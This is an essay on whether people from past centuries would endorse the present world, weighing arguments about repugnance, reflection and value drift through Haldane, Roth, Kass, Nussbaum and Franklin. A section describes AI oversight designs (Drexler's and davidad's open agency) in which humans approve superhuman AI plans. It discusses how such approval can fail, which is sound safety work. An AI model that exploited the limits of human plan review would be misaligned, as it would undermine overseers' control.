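# Would people of past centuries have endorsed the present world?

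## The question, and the two arguments that rest on it

Would people of past centuries have endorsed the present world? This thought experiment about moral change imagines showing today's world to a person from 1800 or earlier (the visitor from the past) and asking whether they approve. Writers on the long-run future use the imagined answer as evidence about how far people should trust their first reaction to a future that differs greatly from the world they know. The answer also bears on AI safety, since some proposals in that field have people approve plans drafted by far more capable systems.

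A parish priest from Burgundy who left the year 1780 to spend a day in present-day Dijon would find hot running water and fresh fruit in February. He would meet nobody with smallpox scars and hardly any parents who have buried a child, though he buries children every winter. He would also learn that France has no king, that most of the city stays away from Mass, that a woman presides over the court, and that the mayor has just married two men to each other. He would probably thank God for some of this and grieve over the rest. It is far from obvious whether he would endorse the present world overall.

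### Who judges, from how close, and what

The answer depends heavily on who the visitor is. Suppose she is a slave cutting sugar cane in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, also in 1780. The news that no country's law now lets one person own another will probably outweigh anything she dislikes about the clothes or the churches. The plantation's owner will learn from the same news that his heirs have lost their fortune, and a bishop will first notice how few people attend church. Most people alive in 1800 worked the land and owned little, so a count of everyone's views would favour those with the most to gain in food, health and safety. But the people whose consent a reform needed at the time were mostly landowners, clergy and officials, and a writer who claims that the past would have vetoed the present is really talking about them.

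It also matters how the visitor meets the present, and a description gives the least contact with it. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky writes that a description of today's world could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived 1,000 years ago, or even 50, although he thinks today's world is probably much better. He argues that a described world sounds dull if it leaves out conflict, homogeneous if it shows only one way of life, and alien because people value many things about their lives that they could not list, so any description seems to lack something. Karnofsky also polled several hundred people on a set of utopias, some from books and some he invented, and none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated one stressed freedom of choice and gave little detail of daily life. The poll suggests that descriptions of good worlds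 tend to get a lukewarm reception, but the respondents were living people judging invented futures, so it cannot settle how anyone from 1800 would react to the real present.

A person from the past who visited the present briefly would not have to guess what it is like, but would be shocked by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* imagines this happening to Benjamin Franklin in the early 21st century. If the visitor stayed for years, the shock would wear off, but living here would also change how he judges the present. After ten years among neighbours who find a woman judge unremarkable, the priest may find her unremarkable too, and it is hard to say whether he has learned something or merely got used to it.

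The answer may also depend on whether the visitor judges health and wealth or morals, religion and family. In an online discussion in January 2012, one participant imagined a time traveller who goes back 500 years and describes present-day Western Europe to an average nobleman: warm water, light and good clothes for everybody, peasants who can cross the world in a few hours, lives of eighty years, hardly any violent death, and no war in the region for over sixty years. The participant thought the nobleman would take this for Utopia, and a peasant even more so. Another participant challenged the first to name one change in culture or norms that the nobleman would approve of. On this view, modern Europeans would look to him much as a paperclip maximizer (a stock figure in writing on AI, a machine that cares only about making paperclips) looks to people today, because his values have practically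 died out among them, however warm, healthy and well travelled they are.

People suggested changes the nobleman might welcome, but most of the suggestions turned out to depend on their wording. Someone said he would be glad that the elite no longer kill one another in useless duels. The challenger asked whether that meant an elite that no longer cared about its honour. The same person thought the nobleman would welcome a rich class that shares power instead of handing it to a king, but the challenger doubted that the rich do share it. A perhaps more plausible suggestion was that he would like a world in which a man who buys influence from the wrong person isn't beheaded for it.

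Another reply to the challenge was that the nobleman need not share modern values. He only has to find that the gains outweigh the losses, and at least a large minority of his contemporaries would want to move. That may well be true, but someone can want to move to the modern world without endorsing it. The nobleman could gladly take the doctors and the hot water for himself and still do everything in his power to stop his own country from becoming the place that has them. The arguments that people base on the thought experiment concern how he would judge his country's future, and whether he would want to move there is only loosely related to that.

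One participant objected that the description left out the workers in poor countries who make the good clothes. The nobleman was hearing about only the top half of a society. Some of his contemporaries would presumably have minded the omission less than people do now, since the society in Thomas More's *Utopia*, published in 1516, has slaves. Nobody in the discussion cited a letter or a diary, and when one person asserted that medieval people took religion very seriously, another asked how anyone knows what peasants thought. The discussion is useful for showing where the question divides, but its claims about what noblemen of 1512 believed are guesswork.

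### Three kinds of endorsement

The word "approve" also has three senses here. *Immediate endorsement* is a person's approval or rejection of a world when they first see or hear of it, based on the values they already hold. *Later endorsement* is the approval that the person or their descendants give after living with a change. *Idealized endorsement* is the approval the person would give under better conditions, such as fuller information and careful reflection, and it has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

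Votes for women show how much the three can differ. If someone had proposed the idea to an English farm labourer in 1800, his immediate answer would almost certainly have been no, although a few writers had begun to argue for it in the 1790s. He might have said that a household has one interest and its head speaks for it, that women know nothing of public affairs, that husbands and wives would quarrel, or that scripture places a wife under her husband. He might also have been baffled, since he had no vote himself. His wife might well have given the same answer.

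His descendants say yes. British women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, and no party of any size now proposes to take it away. But the descendants grew up under the arrangement they are judging. Had Britain kept the vote from women and schooled its children accordingly, they might approve of that just as warmly. So it is hard to tell from later endorsement whether a change was an improvement or only *value drift*, which is change over time in what people care about, for better or worse. Endorsement is stronger evidence of improvement when people remember both arrangements and remain free to go back. It is almost no evidence under *lock-in*, where someone has fixed one set of values or institutions so firmly that later people cannot revise them.

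To estimate idealized endorsement, we imagine showing the labourer the record of countries where women have voted for a century. Some of his objections were predictions, and the record answers them, since families there have survived and women follow politics. But he also believes that God set husbands over wives, which election results can't refute. He might abandon that belief after long talks with believers who read the same scripture differently, or he might not. Whoever makes the estimate has to decide what careful reflection includes. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, requires the same decision. If careful reflection is defined to include adopting the opinions of the 2020s, the definition guarantees that the labourer will endorse the present.

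### The repugnance argument

Some writers use the visitor from the past to cast doubt on present reactions to the future. Laid out in steps, their argument goes like this:

1. On seeing the present world, most people of 1800 or earlier would have recoiled from important parts of it. (Empirical.)
2. Many of those parts are improvements. (Moral.)
3. People today react to unfamiliar futures in much the same way as past people would have reacted to the present. (Empirical.)
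4. If people recoil from good changes nearly as often as from bad ones, their recoil is a poor guide to which kind of change they face. (A rule about evidence, neither empirical nor moral.)
5. So when people today recoil from a proposed future, their recoil is weak evidence against it.

Karnofsky makes an empirical claim about past people and a moral claim about the present in a single sentence, and the two claims need different support. Old writings, travellers and surveys can all bear on whether past people would have recoiled, but they can't show that the changes were good. People with present-day values make that judgment, and the visitor would dispute it. Someone who believes that secular Europe has lost more than it gained can accept every historical fact in the argument and still conclude that the priest was right to recoil.

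The rule about evidence also asks for more than the historical cases supply. What counts is how much more often people recoil from bad changes than from good ones, which is the ratio

P(recoil | bad change) / P(recoil | good change).

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a person starts out thinking that a proposed future is as likely to be bad as good, and that people recoil from 90 percent of bad futures. If they also recoil from 80 percent of good ones, their recoil should raise the probability that this future is bad only slightly, from 50 to about 53 percent. If they recoil from only 20 percent of good ones, the probability should rise to about 82 percent.

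The priest in Dijon is a case of good changes that look bad, at least on the moral premise. Estimating the ratio also requires three other kinds of case. The first is the many good changes that looked good from the start, such as the hot water and the end of smallpox. The second is bad changes that looked bad, which are poorly recorded because people who recoiled from a bad idea often stopped it. The third is bad changes that people welcomed or let pass, which are easier to find because they usually went ahead. A writer who collects only the good changes that once looked repugnant cannot tell how strongly recoil indicates that a change is bad.

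### The idealization argument

Other writers take the same history as a reason to change whose approval counts:

1. If the changes since 1800 had needed the immediate endorsement of the people then living, those people would have blocked many of them. (Empirical.)
2. Many of the blocked changes were improvements, and to lose them would have been a serious loss. (Moral.)
3. The approval of the people whom a change affects still matters, so nobody may simply ignore it. (Moral.)
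4. With fuller information and careful reflection, the same people would have approved of the improvements and rejected changes for the worse. (Empirical in form, though the answer depends on what counts as careful reflection, and that is partly a moral choice.)
5. So idealized endorsement should decide, and immediate endorsement should not.

This conclusion goes much further than giving less weight to people's immediate recoil, because it makes the decision depend on a judgment that nobody has actually made. The argument rests mostly on the claim that past people would have come to endorse the present world on reflection. Without that claim, the history shows that immediate endorsement is a bad test but not what should replace it, and later endorsement is still one option.

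The participant who spoke up for the nobleman in 2012 rejected that claim. This participant allowed that a better grasp of the natural world might have loosened the nobleman's values somewhat, but thought the moral changes of recent centuries owed too much to peculiar historical forces for his extrapolated values to converge on modern ones. If that is right, requiring even the idealized endorsement of past people would have blocked some of what people today count as progress. Anyone who makes the argument would then have to give up either idealized endorsement as the test or the belief that those changes were improvements.

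I would also put pressure on the word "blocked".

The claim about blocking is open to doubt too. Change came in pieces, and at each point the people in power accepted one piece or lost a fight over it, so nobody in 1800 faced a vote on the whole of the present. Karnofsky says that people improve things one step at a time and grow uneasy about a world that is too many steps away. A rule that the living must endorse the next step might have allowed much of what a vote on the entire package would have stopped. But the same rule can also lead a society, through steps that each seemed fine, to a world that none of the people who started out would have wanted.

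### Why the question bears on AI

In a family of AI safety designs called open agency, people's role would be roughly to approve a package. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, proposed the idea in 2023 as an alternative to the older picture of a single powerful agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In his design, separate systems do separate jobs. People supply a goal as a prompt, and several generative models produce rival plans, most of which go unused. Other models, independent of the planners, compare and criticise the plans and help with the selection. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under schedules and budgets, while monitors check the results and people revise the plan. Drexler has in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says explicitly that people choose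 among the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs, and he claims that the pattern extends to superintelligent-level capabilities in every role.

Drexler notes that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles, even when the labour is divided. The people who choose may therefore face a *superhuman plan*, meaning an AI-made plan that its human judges could not have made and may not fully understand. Drexler replies in part that the planners must write the plan out, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In a comment, Drexler adds that interpretability is important for proposals and less important for the processes that develop them. That seems sensible for a factory, but someone judging a plan that would remake a society is in about the same position as the nobleman with the time traveller. Both must rely on a far better informed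 source to describe a place they have never seen.

David Dalrymple (davidad) had already proposed a more formal design in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly, who explain the design at length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), trace its name and many of its main ideas to Drexler. It separates learning (how the world works, and what people want from it) from planning, and planning from acting in real time. AI services that Dalrymple calls elicitors help people express what they want in the language of a formal model of the world. He would tune some elicitors to search for futures that satisfy every wish on the current list but that people would strongly disapprove of, presumably so that people can correct the list. Before a policy is deployed, stakeholders receive reports on it and on where the world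 is heading without it, then use a collective rule, such as a weighted majority vote, to decide whether to deploy it.

Dalrymple marked this draft as largely outdated in 2024, when he was running the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme originally aimed, among other things, to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, the programme would broaden its own toolkit and stop investing in specialised AI systems to use it. The AI Objectives Institute's *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* starts instead with small decisions such as participatory budgeting, where voters can mostly see what they are voting on.

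Both the elicitors and the stakeholder vote rely on immediate endorsement, in which people judge a described future by the values they hold now. davidad says he is not aiming for coherent extrapolated volition. He wants a formal property that limits some of the most important bad outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, for example that everyone has enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. He also suggests that the founding coalition could limit the top-level policy to some number of decades to avoid certain kinds of lock-in. This partly answers the idealization argument, since people can approve these minimum conditions without approving the future as a whole.

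The nobleman is still a hard case for it. A plan could guarantee him far more than his previous standard of living while his religion and his idea of honour disappeared within two generations, and a floor that counts only resources would not be breached. If the stakeholders also count faith and honour, they may rule out changes that their own descendants would welcome. Overruling them based on what they would say after careful reflection requires a way to estimate that, and in an open agency the most capable estimator is likely to be an AI system.

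## The argument that good change can look repugnant beforehand

The repugnance argument dates back at least to 1923, when the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a lecture in Cambridge on the future of science, published the next year as *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*. Haldane says that people have greeted every great physical or chemical invention, from fire to flying, as an insult to some god. He thinks biological inventions get a worse reception because they strike people as perversions. By a biological invention he means a new relationship between people, or between people and other living things, that belongs to biology more than to physics or ethics. He counts about six so far, including the domestication of animals, the use of fungi to make alcohol and, in his own day, contraception.

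Haldane's main example is milk. A milkmaid takes by hand the milk that should have gone from a cow to her calf, and people drink it, cook with it or let it rot into cheese. To show how this might look to someone who had never heard of dairying, Haldane asks his audience to imagine drinking any of the cow's other secretions. Wine and beer would look no better, since both come from decay. Yet his contemporaries found all of it natural and had built small rituals around it, so milking a cow by electricity or drinking beer from a teacup seemed faintly disgusting. He concludes that a biological invention tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual. Dairy farms in rich countries now milk by machine, and hardly anyone minds.

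Haldane tells his listeners this so that they will excuse his forecast of ectogenesis, the growing of babies outside the womb. He presents the forecast as an essay by an imaginary, rather stupid undergraduate 150 years later. In the essay, scientists produce the first such child in 1951, the Pope condemns the practice in 1960, and France produces 60,000 children a year this way by 1968. By the student's time, fewer than 30 percent of British children are carried in the womb. The student concedes that the old family life had much to commend it and that his great-grandparents were better off in certain respects, but he counts the change as a gain.

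Haldane's main reason is selective breeding. Only a small, supposedly superior minority become the parents of the next generation, and the student notes that Britain adopted its strict standard of selection a generation after Germany. Haldane makes fun of eugenic officials elsewhere in the lecture, but he seems to have expected people to accept this kind of selection eventually, as they had accepted drinking milk. Ten years later Germany passed a law under which doctors sterilised some 400,000 people by force. State-run breeding now repels most people, probably more than it repelled an educated audience in 1923. It would have been a terrible mistake to ignore disgust at eugenics because disgust at milk had proved misguided.

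Haldane gives little historical evidence. He cites nobody who recoiled on first encountering milking, and his list includes only inventions that people kept.

In *Eutopia is Scary* (January 2009), Yudkowsky applies the same thought to whole societies. He allows that Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since the 18th century, but thinks Franklin would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The argument therefore holds even if a visitor from the past would judge the present better on balance. Yudkowsky says a future that went well would likewise shock a person of the 21st century because it was better, not because of a hidden flaw or evil means. He thinks nobody has written a convincing utopia partly because authors try to make their ideal worlds comforting and safe.

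After four decades around futurists, the economist Robin Hanson reports that audiences are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which quickly makes them uncomfortable. He thinks that if people had really understood what changes were coming, most would probably have voted against most of the changes in history. Usually, they dismiss the forecasts as science fiction, and the changes go ahead. In the spring of 2023, with language models in mind, Hanson argued that if long-run change has been good on net, it happened partly because people didn't foresee it. He therefore considers it dangerous when many people suddenly see far ahead, since they may vote to stop one change after another until progress stops. He regards AI systems as one more kind of descendant with unfamiliar values.

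His two examples are nuclear energy, which the public pictured vividly fifty years ago and, as he puts it, basically voted against, and the genetic engineering of humans. These suggest that a vivid forecast can lead people to reject a technology, but they don't show that rejecting it was a mistake, and for genetic engineering nobody yet knows. Harmful changes have also gone ahead because people didn't foresee the harm. Drivers bought leaded petrol for decades before most of them learned that it was poisoning children, and a clear forecast of this in 1925 would have done a lot of good.

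### Repugnance that faded, and repugnance that grew

Better evidence than Haldane's comes from trades that people once restricted and now accept. The economist Alvin Roth's *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) lists several dozen transactions that some people wanted to make and others found repugnant enough to limit or ban. Roth uses "repugnant" broadly, and says that "distasteful" or "undignified" would fit some of the transactions better. For example, Christian Europe condemned lending money at interest for centuries but now accepts it, as in mortgages, although Islamic law, as most people interpret it, still forbids it.

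Life insurance is a more instructive case. Roth, citing the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's 1979 history of the business, says that it seems to have had to overcome repugnance in the early 1800s, because it seemed to involve setting a price on one's own life and then betting on the date of one's death. Some of this repugnance had a real basis, since a stranger who can buy a policy on your life gains when you die. Lawmakers responded with "insurable interest" laws, which specify who may be a beneficiary, and in 1911 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court wrote that a policy without such an interest gives its holder a "sinister counter interest" in the death. So people got used to a version of life insurance from which the law had removed part of what made it repugnant. Where that part remains, as when investment funds buy up the policies of elderly or terminally ill people, so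 does the repugnance, and the insurance industry appeals to it when lobbying against such funds.

The acceptance of dissection was less straightforward. Surgeons in the 1820s bought corpses from grave robbers because British law supplied only the bodies of executed murderers, and Roth quotes an 1824 editorial in *The Lancet* which complained that this rule kept up the public's prejudice against dissection. The Anatomy Act of 1832 widened the legal supply, largely by giving anatomists the unclaimed bodies of people who had died in workhouses and hospitals. Parliament therefore solved the problem partly by ignoring the repugnance of the poor. Visitors to touring exhibitions now pay to look at partly dissected bodies in artful poses.

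Some practices have also become more repugnant over time. Roth says of his list that "the arrow of time points in both directions". Many Europeans once paid for the voyage to America by selling several years of their labour, but an American today may not sell himself into servitude even if he wants to. States once routinely hired mercenaries. Both kinds of change shaped bankruptcy law. Courts in colonial America could send a debtor to prison or into servitude, and lawmakers softened those rules as debt came to seem less shameful and servitude more so.

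Moral attitudes have tightened as well as loosened, so it isn't reasonable to treat all repugnance as timidity that wears off with exposure. People today are at least as proud of the repugnance they have acquired, above all at slavery, as of the repugnance they have lost. The first people to feel horror at the slave trade were a minority, and the trade was considered a respectable business. If they had followed a rule of discounting moral repugnance, they would have discounted their own horror.

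Repugnance is also a poor guide because it is hard to predict. Many places ban dwarf tossing, in which a large person throws a small one for sport, while Finland hosts a world championship in wife carrying. French courts upheld a ban on dwarf tossing even though the man who lost his work argued that his dignity lay in having a job. The timing of changes in repugnance is hard to predict too. Roth finds that repugnance can persist for a very long time, but that institutions may change fairly quickly once it shifts. His example is the ban on same-sex marriage, which rested on a repugnance dating back at least to biblical antiquity, and which a Massachusetts court ended quite suddenly.

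Roth's main concern is the sale of kidneys, which most countries forbid although thousands of patients die waiting for a transplant. He reports that one participant in a discussion among transplant specialists thought almost everybody feels repugnance in the first ten seconds and then gets beyond it with careful thinking. Some come to favour a market, while others stay against it for reasons that go deeper than their first response. This is one person's impression of one professional group, but accounts of how immediate reactions change with reflection are rare.

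### Kass, Midgley and Nussbaum on trusting disgust

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), written after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass defends the widespread horror at the idea of cloning people. He grants that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things they once found repugnant, "though, one must add, not always for the better". But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give a fully adequate argument against incest between a father and a consenting daughter, or against eating human flesh. To him, people who explain the wrongness of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding seem to miss most of what is wrong with it. He says nobody finds the horror suspect because it lacks a full argument, and that we are rightly suspicious of those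 who would reason it away. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a widespread repugnance mere timidity or superstition.

Kass also gives reasons against cloning that don't depend on trusting disgust. He argues that the first attempts would be experiments on children who could not consent, that a clone would be his own parent's twin, and that choosing a child's entire genetic make-up would turn having children into a kind of manufacture.

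The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2009, called Kass's remark about yesterday's repugnances "quite an admission". The remark creates a problem for Kass because, if some repugnances were mistaken, he needs a way to identify the wise ones, and the words "in crucial cases" don't supply one. A set of university lecture notes on Kass's "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997) gives some awkward cases: people who feel disgust at kissing someone of another race, or at women or Black people being in charge of white men. Wide agreement doesn't distinguish these repugnances from repugnance at incest, since whole societies once shared these too. The age of a repugnance doesn't distinguish them either, judging by the history of same-sex marriage.

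Kass also reads habituation in the opposite way from Haldane. For Haldane, the fact that people came to find milk natural shows that there was never much wrong with it. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything, the beast. He complains that films, jokes and earlier reproductive technologies have made people readier to accept cloning, and he includes in vitro fertilisation, which he says began the turn towards manufacture. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, read him as relying on repugnance against IVF too, and presume he would extend the view to a range of technologies for enhancing people. Millions of people now owe their lives to IVF, and most of their parents would call it good, though people once shuddered at it. Kass can answer that these parents have got used to it, so the fact that a repugnance faded fits both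 readings.

Kass was less confident when he later wrote about drugs that alter body and mind. *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and the Wisdom of Reflecting on Repugnance* quotes him as saying that in this area "initial repugnances are hard to translate into sound moral arguments".

In a 2000 essay about biotechnology and the "yuk factor", the English philosopher Mary Midgley offered a milder defence of repugnance than Kass's. She rejected the opposition between reason and feeling, arguing that a strong feeling usually contains a thought, which we should identify and then judge. On this view, repugnance deserves consideration but doesn't settle the question, and the burden falls on everyone in the argument, whereas Kass puts it on one side.

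Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, answered Kass in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) by arguing that people who feel disgust usually think something will contaminate them, often because it reminds them of their own animal bodies. People have projected this disgust onto Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes, who posed no danger to them. Nussbaum trusts indignation more because it involves the belief that someone has done wrong or caused harm, which other people can examine. She therefore argues that disgust should not be a reason for making an act illegal.

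I think the distinction improves the repugnance argument, because "recoil" covers reactions that deserve different amounts of trust. A reader who objected to Hanson said that he and his friends generally welcome new technology but fear advanced AI because it might kill everyone. Whether or not that fear is justified, it is a prediction of harm, and the history of milk and beer has little bearing on it. People probably predict harm from bad changes more often than from good ones, even if they predict poorly, while a feeling of uncleanness may reflect little except unfamiliarity. But the distinction doesn't cover every case. If families and friendships slowly came to mean less to people, it might be that no one had been wronged, and a person who minded would have neither kind of feeling that Nussbaum describes.

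### Critics who predicted correctly

In October 2025 the blogger algon33 published *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay arguing that the old warnings people quote to dismiss new ones were factually correct. Critics warned that coffee shops would destroy the social order, that machines would put textile workers out of work, and that television would ruin reading, and Socrates argued that books would weaken memory. Revolutionaries did meet in coffee shops, machines did take the weavers' work, and hardly anybody now recites an epic from memory. Those who warned that easier divorce would lead to much more of it were also right. Those who said that tolerance of homosexuality would lead to tolerance of other things they thought degenerate can also say, by their own standards, that it did.

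algon33 doesn't claim that the critics were right to oppose the changes. They got many details wrong, often went by mood instead of a definite model, and did not foresee how large the benefits would be. The changes were worth it on net "in my view", algon33 writes, and stresses the last three words. People of the past would probably see present lives as poorer in ways that follow from the innovations they feared, such as the loss of singing together for entertainment or of children roaming alone.

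The blogger titotal accused algon33 of cherry-picking examples. Predictions of the Rapture have failed dozens of times, the Y2K computer bug did not cause mass death, legal same-sex marriage did not lead to legal bestiality, and Dungeons & Dragons did not turn its players into satanists. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to those who list only the silly warnings. Y2K is a doubtful example for either side, because programmers spent years and a great deal of money fixing the bug, and a warning that people heed looks like a false alarm afterwards.

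Other readers narrowed the claim. One distinguished warnings of moral decline from warnings of catastrophe, and thought that the accuracy of past warnings about decline was little reason to trust warnings about catastrophe. The same reader suspected that some of the feared reforms resulted from a trend and did not cause it. On this view, same-sex marriage became legal because attitudes to sex had already loosened, so a critic who warned that legalizing it would loosen them further predicted the outcome without identifying its cause.

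Even with those limits, the essay undercuts the idea that past people found changes repugnant only because they misunderstood them. A handloom weaver who hated the power loom in 1820 knew well what it would do to his wages. People who now call mechanisation good weigh cheap cloth for millions against the ruin of his trade, and he might have weighed them differently even with all the figures in front of him. In such cases the repugnance argument rests almost entirely on its moral premise. Telling the weaver more facts would not obviously help the idealization argument either.

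### How much weight recoil deserves

Yudkowsky warns against misusing this argument, calling "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs. He adds that the vast majority of possible changes make things worse, so very few discomforts come from things getting better.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that 10 percent of possible changes are good, that 80 percent of the good ones repel people at first, and that 95 percent of the bad ones do. Out of 1,000 possible changes, 80 are good and repellent and 855 are bad and repellent. The chance that a repellent change is good is then

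0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6 percent.

If people recoil from only 50 percent of bad changes, the sum becomes 0.080 / 0.530, or about 15.1 percent. The same figures also give the chance that a change is good when nobody recoils from it:

| Share of bad changes that repel | Chance that a repellent change is good | Chance that a change which doesn't repel is good |
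|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 8.6 percent | 30.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 15.1 percent | 4.3 percent |

In the first case, the repugnance argument is right that recoil is weak evidence, because it lowers the chance that the change is good only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. That does little to defend the repellent change, which was probably bad before anyone reacted and still is. The absence of recoil triples the chance that the change is good, so someone who accepts these numbers should still pay attention to how people react.

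In the second case, good changes repel people more often than bad ones do, so repugnance counts in favour of a change. To accept this, a person would have to believe that human moral reactions are less reliable than a coin toss. Few would defend that belief explicitly, but people who treat outrage at a proposal as a sign of its merit are roughly assuming it.

The share of good changes that once repelled people is easy to confuse with the share of repellent changes that turn out well. In the example, a historian who studied good changes would find that 80 percent of them once repelled people, but a repellent change has a 9 to 15 percent chance of turning out well.

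The estimate that 10 percent of changes are good is the figure most open to dispute. Yudkowsky is talking about all possible changes, and most random changes to a society would presumably damage it. Actual proposals come from people who are trying to improve something. If half of them were good, and the other numbers stayed at 80 and 95 percent, a repellent proposal would have a 46 percent chance of being good. The argument is therefore much stronger for a reform that somebody has thought through than for a future that might come about without anyone planning it. Its force also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A one-in-ten chance of a large gain may justify a trial in one town that the town can end, but it would hardly justify anything that risked lock-in.

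### Judging a change after it has shaped the judge

These sums all assume that someone can say which changes were good, but the people who judge this grew up after the changes and partly because of them. The online essay *Value evolution* concludes that there can be no evidence, even in principle, that morality has improved. It challenges readers who disagree to describe a possible history in which a whole society believed for a century that the values of several hundred years earlier were better than its own, yet didn't change its values. The essay considers this impossible, because a society that judged the older values better would adopt them. Every society will therefore conclude, looking back, that it has improved, so that conclusion can't distinguish improvement from value drift.

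Yudkowsky's attempt to write fiction about a better future suggests that merely imagining a society can change how someone judges it. He wanted to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, so whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. In this world there are no textbooks, and talking about science in public is bad manners, like giving away the end of a film, so that people can have the pleasure of finding things out. Before long he was wondering whether getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea, and he says he had to make a serious effort to resist. Perhaps he had simply discovered a good argument, but people who grow up in a society have far more time to come round to its ways than he had while imagining one.

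One reply in the discussion under *Value evolution* was that people have often thought themselves worse than their ancestors, as in the Greek myth of the Ages of Man, with its decline from gold to iron, or the Hindu cycle of four ages. Another participant pointed out that these stories describe people who live up to the old standards less well, not people whose standards have become worse. The challenge therefore mostly holds. Its weak point may be the assumption that a society adopts whatever values it admires. Many people who eat meat suspect that it is wrong but continue, and a whole society could presumably admire a value from its past without adopting it.

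A different reply compares two travellers. Someone from the present who arrived in ancient Rome would be horrified by slavery and gladiators. A Roman who arrived here, on this view, would be more puzzled than horrified by their absence, and would wonder how anyone manages without them. People accepted many cruel practices because they knew no other way to keep order or get food, so some apparent changes in values are discoveries of better means. Haldane similarly says that resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue until knowledge of hygiene changed its moral standing. Where this is right, the visitor and the present generation share a standard, and we can say without circularity that things have improved by it. But this explanation doesn't cover every case. Another participant imagined a visitor's fury at mixed marriages and at women in authority, and a third thought that many people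 today would be appalled by a future that forgave all its criminals, even if crime fell as a result.

Another approach is to ask why people changed their minds. *Value evolution* argues that moral advances happen when they suit those in power, and says that American slavery ended as machines were making it uneconomical. If that were the full explanation, present approval of abolition would be a by-product of farm machinery. Participants who knew the history objected that nobody picked cotton by machine on a large scale until the middle of the 20th century, and that Britain abolished slavery across its empire in 1833 after long campaigns by Quakers and evangelicals. Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation, a huge sum at the time. Historians still argue over how far economic interests helped, but a change that people make after decades of argument, even though it leaves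 them worse off, is better evidence of moral learning than one that happened to be profitable.

The reply I find most convincing relies on the judgment of people whom the later world could not have shaped. The enslaved people who rose in Saint-Domingue in 1791 condemned slavery while living under it, so a person who calls its end an improvement is agreeing with them. Opinion at the time was more divided on votes for women. A labourer's wife in 1800 might well have turned down the vote, and one has to decide whether she was content or had never had cause to think about it. A few freethinkers would have welcomed the emptying of the churches, but most of the Burgundian priest's parishioners would have grieved with him, and nearly all those who now count it as a gain have grown up since it happened.

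## What people of past centuries wrote about the future

Writers who died before the modern world took shape never got used to it, so their hopes and fears are a useful check on the judgment of people who grew up in it. Most of those who wrote at length about the future lived in Western Europe or its colonies between 1770 and 1870. Earlier authors usually placed an ideal society somewhere far away, as More did in Utopia, and seldom expected their great-grandchildren to live very differently from themselves. There is therefore much less written evidence of how someone from 1500 would judge the present than of how someone from 1800 would.

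### Franklin, Mercier and Condorcet

In a letter dated to April 1773 in the Franklin Papers (volume 20), Benjamin Franklin told the French physician Jacques Barbeu-Dubourg about three flies that had drowned in a bottle of Madeira wine, two of which revived in the sun. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Time Machine* (2013), he wished for a way to preserve drowned people so that they could be brought back to life. He had "a very ardent desire" to see America a hundred years later, and said he would rather be immersed in a cask of Madeira with a few friends until then than die an ordinary death. If he had been revived in 1873, he would have found an independent republic with railways, which had ended slavery only after a civil war. His wish shows that he was curious about America's future, but not whether he would have approved of it.

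Franklin was more specific in a 1780 letter to the English chemist Joseph Priestley, which the political scientist Alan Houston includes in his edition of Franklin's writings. Franklin regretted being born so soon. Within a thousand years, he thought, people might learn to remove the weight of large objects to move them easily, farmers might double their harvests with less labour, and medicine might prevent or cure every disease, even old age. He wished morals were improving as fast, so that men would stop being wolves to one another. In 1783 he told the president of the Royal Society that he was almost sorry he could not know what people would know in a hundred years. He would surely have been delighted by a modern hospital, but we can't infer from these remarks how he would have reacted to the customs that frighten Yudkowsky's imagined Franklin.

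The French writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier described a whole society in his novel *The Year 2440* (1771). His narrator falls asleep in the Paris of Louis XV and wakes there almost seven centuries later. The streets are clean, and each hospital patient has his own bed, whereas patients in Mercier's Paris often had to share. The king goes about on foot, and one of his predecessors has pulled down the Bastille. A monument honours a Black man as the avenger of the New World, with the broken sceptres of the colonial powers around him.

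The sleeper approves of nearly everything because Mercier designed the city to correct what he disliked in his own. A reader today may approve of less. Scholars have burned most of the royal library and kept what they thought useful in a few cupboards. The state gives atheists a course in physics and banishes those who still don't believe. Wives live under their husbands' authority, and nobody drinks coffee. Mercier imagined hardly any new machines. Someone with his ideals who woke in present-day Paris would be glad about the hospitals but would find no king and no common worship.

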